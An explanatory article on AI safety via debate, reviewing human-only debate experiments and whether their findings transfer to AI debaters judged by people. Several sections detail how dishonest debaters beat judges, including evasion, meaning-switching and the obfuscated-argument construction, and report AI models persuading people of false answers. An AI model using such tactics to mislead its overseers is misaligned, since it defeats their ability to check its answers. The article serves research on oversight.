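# From human debaters to AI debaters: do results from human-only debate experiments transfer?

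## What are human-only debate experiments, and what were they meant to show?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The system that convinces the judge earns a reward and, if training goes well, learns over many debates to give true answers and defend them.

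In a human-only debate experiment, two people argue and a third judges. The researchers know the right answer and count how often the judge finds it. They want to learn about AI–AI–human debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. The researchers who proposed the experiments said from the start that the findings might not apply to AI debaters trained to win.

### The debate game

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) explains the game with a personal assistant that helps people choose a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge, who is the person going on holiday, leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The Alaska debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has nothing to add, and Bali wins.

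The judge here changes sides twice, and would have chosen wrongly if they had stopped at the passport objection. They only had to recognise each good point when someone raised it, without thinking of the passport or knowing about the expedited service themselves. This is how debate is supposed to help a judge reach answers they could not have produced alone.

Most facts relevant to the choice of vacation never come up in the debate. For example, Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, and Hawaii is warm and doesn't require a passport for Americans. All the possible points and replies form a tree, and one debate follows a single path down it. Irving and colleagues argue that one path can represent the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because a debater with a better objection to Bali than the passport would have used it. If the passport objection fails, that is evidence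 that the other objections would have failed too. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot assess a champion's moves but can count the score at the end, and a game between two champions is evidence about which opening move was better. This only works if the rules are strict. A debater who answers "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii loses, because switching concedes that Alaska was not the best answer.

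The hypothesis behind the game is that optimal play, the strategy that wins most often against a given judge and the best possible opponent, produces true, useful answers. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on a simpler claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treat it as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

Nothing in the game rewards truth directly. The debaters want the judge's vote, so honesty is a winning strategy only if judges find honest arguments more convincing even while a capable opponent attacks them. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier. Judges who drop a bias once someone points it out will end up with better answers than they started with, but if judges enjoy having a bias confirmed, the debaters will learn to confirm it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works if judging ability is above some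 threshold and fails if it is below. They presented the threshold only as an intuition, and they did not know whether people are above it.

A single debate transcript is weak evidence either way. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told Filan (2021) in an interview that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side raised all the relevant criticisms. The verdicts matter mainly as a training signal. Over many debates, they should push a system towards answers that survive criticism.

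### Why people took the debaters' places

In 2019, debates in natural language were, in Irving and Askell's words, "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems", and earlier work had stuck to toy problems. In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues had completed with AI debaters, two programs revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, which acted as judge and guessed the digit. That experiment involved no people, and Irving and Askell were worried about how people would judge debates. People have limited attention and many known biases, and only experiments could show how much this affects their judgments.

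Irving and Askell proposed running those experiments without waiting for better AI, by using people as the debaters, which makes the work social science. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, where a hidden person plays the part of the machine, though in their version the person isn't hidden. Human debaters could argue about anything, including the value-laden questions that Irving and Askell expected to give judges the most trouble. Their employer, OpenAI, announced the paper in bolder terms than the paper itself uses, writing in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) that "lessons learned in the human case can be transferred to ML" (machine learning).

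Each experiment was meant to test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Irving and Askell listed conditions a task should meet for the result to be informative. The experimenters must know the truth so that they can score the result, but the judge must not be able to guess it. The judge also needs some facts to check, so a coin toss that only the debaters saw, for example, would not be a useful topic. The full case for an answer should be too long to fit in the debate. The debaters' manner should not reveal who is lying. The debaters must also know more than the judge, because otherwise the judge could decide just as well without them.

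That last condition is hard to meet, because the AI systems of interest out-think their supervisors, and experimenters can't recruit people who do that on demand. Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge instead of debaters who think better. Experimenters create this information asymmetry by hiding something from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a whole science fiction story to read, while the judge saw only their arguments and any short verbatim quotations they chose to reveal. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) wanted a gap in understanding, so they used physics puzzles that their debaters had studied in depth. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble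 inside melts.

The experiments also differ from the original game in how debaters get their answers. In the 2018 proposal, each debater chooses an answer freely, and both may choose the same one. Two people given that choice might both tell the truth simply because they prefer to, so experimenters assign an honest debater to defend the true answer and a dishonest debater to defend a false one.

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends up choosing the true answer. On its own the figure says little about debate, since a judge might do just as well by questioning one expert. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced a comparison called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, true half the time and false half the time, and nobody opposes the adviser. They meant it as a worst case of a common way of training language models, reinforcement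 learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and may end up rewarding whatever merely sounds right. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the opponent is probably earning its keep. To keep the comparison fair, they doubled the consultant's length limits, so that judges could receive as much text and quotation per round in either protocol. (A protocol is the set of rules for an exchange: who speaks, how often, at what length, and what the judge may check.)

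Researchers differed over how much a result could establish. Barnes and colleagues described human experts as "stand-ins for highly capable ML systems". In their view, if a set of debate rules held up against the hardest questions and the most devious dishonest debaters they could find, developers could use those rules to train AI systems with superhuman abilities. If no rules held up, people would probably misjudge such systems too. Irving and Askell doubted that an absolute figure, such as 90% accuracy, would carry over to advanced AI, and put more hope in findings that one protocol reliably beats another.

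### Models can now debate

The original reason for using people no longer applies, because language models can now debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about science and technology, in experiments with 507 human participants. Models can also be trained to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a model to win debates about mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge.

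People are still useful as debaters in some experiments. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* recommends human participants for protocols that language models cannot yet carry out. But the larger difficulty of 2019, that human debaters were only stand-ins for the intended systems, also applies to today's best models. Debate is meant for systems more capable than their supervisors, and eventually for systems more capable than any that exist. Meanwhile, people have become worse stand-ins in some subjects. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI systems increasingly exceed human performance in competition mathematics and coding.

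### From the experiment to the target

A little notation makes it easier to see what an experiment leaves out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, write judge accuracy as a function of two things, the debater model and the judge. Adding the questions and the protocol gives

$$A(J, D, Q, P),$$

the share of questions in $Q$ on which judge $J$ picks the true answer after debaters $D$ have argued under protocol $P$. A human-only experiment measures $A(J_{\text{lab}}, D_{\text{human}}, Q_{\text{known}}, P)$. What a developer would like to know is $A(J_{\text{use}}, D_{\text{AI}}, Q_{\text{open}}, P)$, where the debaters are much stronger and have trained to win, and the questions are ones that nobody can mark. The out-of-domain problem is the doubt whether the measured number says anything reliable about the wanted one.

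Of the four arguments, the protocol is the easiest to carry over, though not always intact. Barnes and colleagues devised a rule that lets a debater put questions to a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. A computer can make such a copy, but with people they had to approximate it, for instance by using teams of two. With $P$ held fixed, the gap between the two numbers splits into three differences, found by changing one argument at a time:

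$$\begin{aligned}
&[A(J_{\text{lab}}, D_{\text{human}}, Q_{\text{known}}) - A(J_{\text{lab}}, D_{\text{AI}}, Q_{\text{known}})] \\
+\;&[A(J_{\text{lab}}, D_{\text{AI}}, Q_{\text{known}}) - A(J_{\text{use}}, D_{\text{AI}}, Q_{\text{known}})] \\
+\;&[A(J_{\text{use}}, D_{\text{AI}}, Q_{\text{known}}) - A(J_{\text{use}}, D_{\text{AI}}, Q_{\text{open}})]
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is the shift in debaters. Researchers can measure this shift only for AI systems they have. Hiding a text from the judge does not remove this difficulty, because access to information is only one way in which future models may be stronger, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. Michael and colleagues similarly say it is unclear how their result would extend to larger gaps in knowledge, or to gaps in reasoning and persuasion.

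With AI debaters, the judges would still be human, which is the main reason to hope that any results transfer, but they would work under different conditions. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, who took turns debating and judging and learned the correct answer after each debate. Judges can't get that feedback on questions without an answer key. The judges in the experiment also had no strong opinions about the stories beforehand, so it did not test whether debate can persuade someone who does. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training a very capable system would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short judgements. Irving and colleagues expected to save human time by training a model to predict the judges' verdicts, in which case most debates would have no human judge.

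The shift from questions with known answers to questions without them involves the one quantity that no experiment can measure, which is how often debate gives the right answer when nobody can check it. Irving and Askell point out that developers with a source of truth would train on it directly instead of using debate, while developers without one can't tell whether debate gave the right answer. Kenton and colleagues faced the same problem seven years later. They chose mathematics because it has reference answers, and they used those answers to measure the results of debate but not in the debate training. However, they had in mind uses like open-ended research and value judgements.

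Debaters also influence this shift, because debates end in small questions put to the judge and the debaters affect which ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the human judge as a function from questions to answers, and distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters would put to them, which could be very different. Suppose a judge is wrong on one ordinary question in a hundred. Debaters who learn to steer every debate toward questions like that one could make the judge wrong nearly all the time, even though the judge would still score 99% on a test of ordinary questions. Because the shift in questions depends on who is debating, researchers cannot measure the three differences separately and add them up.

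Irving and Askell listed "strong out-of-domain generalization" among their reasons to worry and called it "a hard ask". They worried most about false positives, where experiments show a method working when it does not. People may lie badly because they dislike it or lack practice. If only the dishonest side plays badly, the honest side wins, but researchers learn nothing from that win about a trained AI system.

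Failures in human-only experiments seem to transfer to AI debaters better than successes do. If people can find a way to cheat under a set of rules, a more capable AI system presumably can too, though a stronger honest debater might also have caught the cheating. Filan asked Barnes how anyone could become confident in rules that people had tried and failed to break. She did not expect to offer strong assurance. She hoped for principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy, but thought that even then the conclusion about debate would probably be closer to "we can't do any better" than to a reason for trusting it.

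## What did experiments with human debaters find?

Researchers at OpenAI and New York University published the main human-only debate experiments between 2019 and 2023, with mixed results. At OpenAI, dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win arguments about physics. In two experiments at New York University, people answering questions about a story were no more accurate when they could read arguments for both answers. A later experiment there used trained debaters and judges who couldn't see the story. The judges chose the true answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser instead.

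### What makes a good test question

An honest debater can win for reasons unrelated to debate. The judge may have known the answer already, or the dishonest debater may have hesitated too long before replying. Irving and Askell's conditions for a test are meant to rule out such wins. For example, the question should have a known answer that the judge can't guess, and there should be some facts that the judge can check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives three further conditions. There should be enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical analysis. Ideally, the questions should resemble those that people would want AI to answer, in areas such as science or ethics. They can also involve a known bias, so that experimenters can see whether debate reduces or amplifies it.

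Irving and Askell did not expect any one experiment to meet every condition. Some of the conditions conflict with each other. The experimenters have to be sure of the answer while the judge has no idea, and realistic questions are hard to collect in large numbers.

Even with good questions, an experiment needs debaters who lie well. Experimenters can train debaters and keep the ones who win most, but they still won't know for sure whether a better dishonest strategy exists.

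### Informal debates between experts

Apart from a game about the contents of a hidden image, the first trials were a few informal debates about theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. One was about whether P and BPP are probably the same. P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly without making random choices, and BPP is the class they can solve quickly if random choices and a small chance of error are allowed. The debaters could point to a short piece of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia. They wrote out the debate with little input from the layperson in the room, and several other laypeople then read the transcript.

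Even the layperson who had been in the room picked the dishonest debater, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake but didn't know what the judge was thinking.

In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates has any input that makes its output true. The dishonest debater said a circuit with $N$ inputs takes about $N^2$ steps. The honest debater said the number of steps almost certainly grows exponentially. Each could truthfully quote one sentence from Wikipedia and could lie in everything else they said.

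The judge began with basic questions, such as what a qubit is and how the two estimates differ. The honest debater then pressed the opponent to specify the central operation of the supposed fast algorithm. The dishonest debater described a step that subtracts a small amount from the amplitude of one state, a number whose square gives the state's probability, and adds the same amount to the amplitude of another. The honest debater cited the Wikipedia sentence to establish that the probabilities must always add up to one, and showed that the squared amplitudes would not do so after this step. The dishonest debater replied that a measurement afterwards would rescale the amplitudes. The honest debater answered that the laws of physics must also hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its limit. All the judges, including people who saw only the transcript, chose correctly.

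Letting the judge speak probably helped, but the two debates were also about different questions. The quantum question has no proven answer, so expert opinion served as the correct answer. Irving and Askell offered the transcript as an illustration and said it was not real data.

### The OpenAI physics debates

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues tried debate on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. Barnes later told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work. People who knew more physics played the role of the AI systems as strategically as they could, and the researchers changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater won.

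The researchers had planned a more conventional experiment, in which debaters would alternate statements of up to 350 characters and workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk would judge. They would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen no argument or only one explanation. But the workers rushed, so the researchers switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still failed too often, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

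Barnes and colleagues then dropped the statistical comparisons and instead aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They reasoned that honesty should almost always win if it has a systematic advantage. A high target was also quicker to test than a small difference between two conditions.

The puzzles met most of Irving and Askell's conditions, although finding good ones took some work. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why. Other questions turned out to have a second reasonable answer. The researchers ended up relying on a few favourites, so they could learn how debates fail but not how often.

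Honest debaters lost partly because their opponents avoided giving definite answers. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Dishonest debaters also did well when they framed the discussion. They broke the problem down in a misleading way and made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer.

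To stop this, the researchers divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters make a few short claims and object to each other's claims, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. The judge decides the whole debate on the last, narrowest dispute. Suppose the dishonest debater says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The next round might be about the claim that there are five primes up to 10, and the round after that about the claim that two of those five are "between 5 and 10".

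This example shows the next problem, ambiguity. Only 7 lies strictly between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but 5 is counted twice and the total is wrong. The dishonest debater can switch meanings depending on which part the honest debater attacks. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air and sometimes didn't. Honest debaters found it difficult to explain the switch to a judge in 250 characters.

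The solution was cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. The copy doesn't know which claim is now under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it says that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the honest debater attacks the count of two, and if it says that 5 is included, the honest debater attacks the addition. If copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

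Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes more rules added in 2020. Dishonest debaters could drag a debate out by repeatedly returning to the same question, so debaters now had to give up a little of their score to choose the next topic. Declaring a winner also went wrong when claims were uncertain. If something has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who claims 99.99% will look better than an accurate opponent 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the debaters' probabilities with a rule that rewards accuracy. They also screened the judges, who had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

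### Obfuscated arguments

None of these changes solved the problem that eventually stopped the project. Barnes encountered it early on, while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction they must squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued that one pipe would squirt farther because of Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

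Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument, meaning a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, although the honest one may know it exists. Their example is RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. The honest debater can use a standard test to show that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it, so it has no prime factors at all. At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which.

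They did not expect this particular example to fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. A version in formal logic shows how the flaw can become almost impossible to find. Suppose that the dishonest debater has to defend a false claim $F$. They choose a statement $A$ that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and argue:

- (1) $A$
- (2) $A \Rightarrow F$

An "if–then" statement in logic is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of the two claims is wrong, namely claim (1) if $A$ is false and claim (2) if $A$ is true. The honest debater knows that one claim is wrong but has to guess which one to challenge.

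The dishonest debater then picks two more 50% statements, using $B$ to defend claim (1) and $C$ to defend claim (2):

- (1.1) $B \Rightarrow A$
- (1.2) $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$
- (2.1) $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
- (2.2) $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

Each pair really does imply the claim it supports, and again exactly one claim is false:

| If $A$ is | and | the only false claim is |
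|---|---|---|
| false | $B$ is true | (1.1) |
| false | $B$ is false | (1.2) |
| true | $C$ is true | (2.1) |
| true | $C$ is false | (2.2) |

The four cases are equally likely, so the honest debater has a one in four chance of reaching the false claim. Each further round halves that chance. After ten rounds there are 1,024 possible final claims, and only one is false. The judge looks at only one final claim, so the judge will almost always find it true and rule for the dishonest debater.

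In an ordinary debate, statements chosen this way would have to sound relevant. Barnes and Christiano recommend sub-claims that are probably true if the dishonest answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. With enough of these sub-claims, the dishonest debater either ends up defending something true or collects enough false assumptions to prove the dishonest answer. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could do this for every physics question they had studied.

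Telling judges to distrust long arguments doesn't help, because honest arguments can be long too. One honest argument about physics had around 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The debaters' largest disagreement at the last steps was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. A dishonest debater can win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere if judges reject such arguments, or by making an obfuscated argument if judges accept them.

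Barnes and Christiano found no fix, although theorists have since worked on protocols against such arguments. They also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Only a handful of people built these arguments, which is enough to show that debate can fail in this way. It is weak evidence about how often trained debaters would find such arguments, or about subjects where the judge can look up the disputed fact.

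### Arguments about stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, chose a task they could run on a much larger scale. They took their questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for an assigned answer, correct or incorrect, in up to 500 characters with one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, five times as large if that answer was incorrect.

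The 194 judges were Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They always had access to the whole story. In some rounds they also saw the quotations from both sides, and in others they saw both the quotations and the arguments.

Judges' accuracy varied with how the researchers had selected the false answer, so each figure below is a range. With the story alone, accuracy was 62.5% to 70.2%. Adding quotations raised it to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Adding the arguments as well did not help, and accuracy was only 67.7% to 71.7%. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading.

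The writers of the existing arguments had not replied to each other, so there had been little real debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore paid ten writers to argue against the existing arguments. To improve the judging, they tried out 32 freelancers, kept the 16 who did best, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could abstain, but at first they could expect to earn more by abstaining only when they were less than 60% sure.

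After both rounds of argument, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, judges were wrong 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without. The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under either set of payments.

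The questions probably explain this better than the quality of the writing does. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and most of the counter-arguments addressed the argument they were attacking. But some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where both answers were partly defensible. The debaters also had only a small advantage over the judge, because the judge could skim the story or search it for a word.

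### Debates about hidden stories

Michael and colleagues took questions from the same collection but let the judge see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. They chose questions that most readers had answered incorrectly after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Because the story was invented and hidden, judges had little basis for guessing, and in 91% of debates they started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer.

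The participants included twelve undergraduates from the debate team, six researchers on the project, and a master's student with years of training in Jewish legal argument. Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. After that they took turns, with up to 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge saw each round only after both debaters had finished, and so couldn't infer anything from a slow reply. The judge could ask questions between rounds and decided when to end the debate.

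Judges stated a probability for each answer, and their score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability they gave to the true answer and $t$ is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once with 50% on each answer would score −1. One who gave the true answer 90% after two extra rounds would score about −0.25. Judges do best on average under this rule by reporting what they actually believe. Debaters scored the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their own answer.

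Judge accuracy was 84% in 154 debates and 74% in 96 consultancies. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remains so after adjusting for differences in judges' skill (p = 0.0487). A 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from about zero to about 21 points, but this treats the sessions as independent. They weren't fully independent, since the same people judged many of them and several questions came from the same story. Michael and colleagues also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so the mix of people differed between the two.

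Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story and consultants 5.8%, so judges did better in debates with less evidence. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can point out this kind of omission.

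In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Michael and colleagues found this encouraging because better debaters and more patient judges would avoid many of these errors. But they analysed only debates that ended in a wrong verdict, so they were bound to find mistakes by honest debaters and not by dishonest ones. If a dishonest debater missed a lie that would have won, the judge chose the right answer and the debate counted as a success. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that some of the judges' accuracy may come from such mistakes, which are hard to spot because a reviewer would have to invent the better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

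Judges were also too confident. When they were at least 95% sure in a debate, they were right 88% of the time.

In a smaller part of the experiment, GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, replaced the human debaters, while the judges were still human. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference to their accuracy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at persuading judges of false answers. They were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the false answer, but only 74% when it argued for the true one.

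Michael and colleagues concluded that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. Accuracy did rise in debate, from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with people, and fall in consultancy, from 80% to 74%. However, neither change is statistically significant, and two data points are weak evidence about debaters more skilled than people. GPT-4 may also have lied badly because its developers had trained it to be honest, so the comparison may reflect that training as well as skill.

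### Why the results differ

The experiments with stories used the same source of questions but differed in almost everything else:

| | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes | Only the debaters' quotations |
| Length | One argument each | An argument and a counter-argument each | Until the judge stopped |
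| Judge could ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Accuracy with debate | 67.7–71.7% | 72.2%, with 7.1% abstaining | 84% |
| Comparison | 72.3–74.0%, quotations without arguments | 74.8%, quotations without arguments | 74%, consultancy |

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons for their better result. Their debaters had to expect another round in which the opponent could expose a lie, while the freelance writers never had to defend their final arguments. Their judges could clear up misunderstandings, which had already seemed important in Irving and Askell's informal debates. Their judges also had to rely on the debaters because they couldn't open the story, which judges with access may learn more from by skimming. No one has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each of them, or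 the debaters' skill, contributed.

The results also conflict less than the titles suggest, because the experiments made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the best quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one who may be lying. Both results could hold if opponents help mainly by bringing out evidence that a lone adviser would hide, since Parrish and colleagues' judges already had that evidence in every condition with quotations. Michael and colleagues did not test quotations from both sides without arguments, so their experiment can't separate the value of the debaters' reasoning from the value of their quotations.

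The results from the stories and the physics puzzles are harder to reconcile. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but a few genuine quotations can often settle what happened in a story. In the physics debates, the judge had to follow the reasoning, and the researchers were looking for the hardest cases. They also aimed for 90% accuracy, which the 84% reached in the story debates would have missed. The shortfall is smaller than it seems, because some of the story questions were faulty or ambiguous, and Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

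## How do AI debaters differ from human ones?

Human liars hesitate, and most people have little practice at defending answers they know to be false. AI systems write faster than people, know about more subjects, and can debate against exact copies of themselves. Some of these differences make debate look better in human-only experiments than it would look in AI–AI–human debates, and others make it look worse:

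| Difference | How debate looks in human-only experiments, compared with AI–AI–human debates |
|---|---|
| Human liars give themselves away | Better |
| Human experts have mostly practised telling the truth | Better |
| AI systems write faster and make more claims | Unclear, though consultancy probably looks better |
| AI systems know about more subjects | Unclear |
| Developers train current models to be honest | Worse, for as long as the models lie reluctantly |
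| Two copies of a model are equally skilled | Worse |
| Two copies of a model have the same blind spots | Better |

### Signs of lying

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe "tells" that give a liar away, such as tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to make up a plausible lie. A judge who relies on tells may do much worse with AI debaters, which need not show any.

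Irving and Askell ran into this problem with a game they built for human debaters. Two debaters, but not the judge, see a photograph of a cat or a dog. One argues for the correct animal and the other for the wrong one. They can draw rectangles on the photograph to show which part they mean, but the judge sees only the outlines. At the end, each debater reveals a single pixel, the only part of the game where they can't lie.

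In one example, the photograph shows a puppy. The honest debater draws a rectangle around a long, floppy ear. The dishonest debater marks part of the same ear and says it is the pointed ear of a cat. The honest debater answers that part of the cat's head would then be where the photograph shows bricks. The dishonest debater says the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest debater replies that one small rectangle would then contain an edge, but the rectangle is all one colour. The dispute is now small enough to check with a single pixel, and the dishonest debater resigns.

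The honest debater won most of these games when people played them informally. But Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because the judge could also win with the trick of giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the photograph as possible. The honest debater only has to describe what is there, while the liar has to invent an animal quickly, which is hard for people but might not be for an AI system.

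Research on lie detection helps explain why the trick works. People are bad at spotting lies when they can use any sign they like. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 24,483 people who were on average only four percentage points more accurate than guessing. In the paper's own experiments with written statements, people's free judgements of honesty separated true statements from false ones with 50% to 52% accuracy, while ratings of how detailed the statements were did so with 65% to 67% accuracy. The researchers also had four interviewers question 44 people, about half of whom were lying. The interviewers believed anyone who scored at least six out of ten for detail and were right 79% of the time.

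Human liars can therefore be detected by what they leave out, but judges rarely use this cue unless someone points it out. A protocol that asks for a lot of detail would draw attention to it unintentionally. With AI debaters, the amount of detail would no longer show who is lying, but asking for it could still be useful because it gives the opponent more claims to attack.

Tells make debate look better in human-only experiments than it should, though how much depends on the experiment. In Michael and colleagues' written debates, for example, judges could not detect lying from voice, face or timing. Tells also help judges in consultancy, so they probably distort the comparison between debate and consultancy less than they distort the accuracy figure for either.

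### Practice at lying

Debaters who don't give themselves away when they lie can still be bad at making a false case. Irving and Askell warned that experts recruited as debaters may be "experts only in trying to tell the truth". Scientists spend years learning to give correct explanations and seldom have to invent a false one that survives questioning. Irving and Askell thought that law, politics and philosophy might be exceptions. The competitive debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment were used to arguing either side, but defending one side of an open question is different from denying what a story plainly says.

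*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion towards true and false answers separately. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. A persuader tried to steer them towards an assigned answer over chat. The persuader was either a person, who earned money for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer more often with Claude than with a human persuader, by 3.5 percentage points when that answer was true and by 10.3 points when it was false.

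Claude's lead over people was larger for false answers, as one would expect if people lie less well than they tell the truth. But part of the difference may arise because quiz takers already followed people 85% of the time when the answer was true, which left Claude little room to do better. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, whose lead over people was statistically significant only for false answers. They took their human figures from the earlier experiment.

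Claude's advantage over human persuaders also shrank with exposure. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point with each further question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the false answer, and human persuaders showed no such decline. AI liars may therefore show distinctive signs that people can learn to recognise. Liu and colleagues found that both models repeated the same rhetorical patterns more than people did. In an AI–AI–human debate, though, both debaters would do this, so the repetition might not reveal which one is lying.

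When human debaters lie unconvincingly, human-only results make debate look more effective. Most of these experiments paid people to lie, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Speed, volume and breadth of knowledge

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared current models with expert human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. The persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations.

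In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy, chatted by text with a persuader arguing for that position, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or a leading model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, and the researchers did not tell participants which. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

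| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | Lead of unconstrained AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

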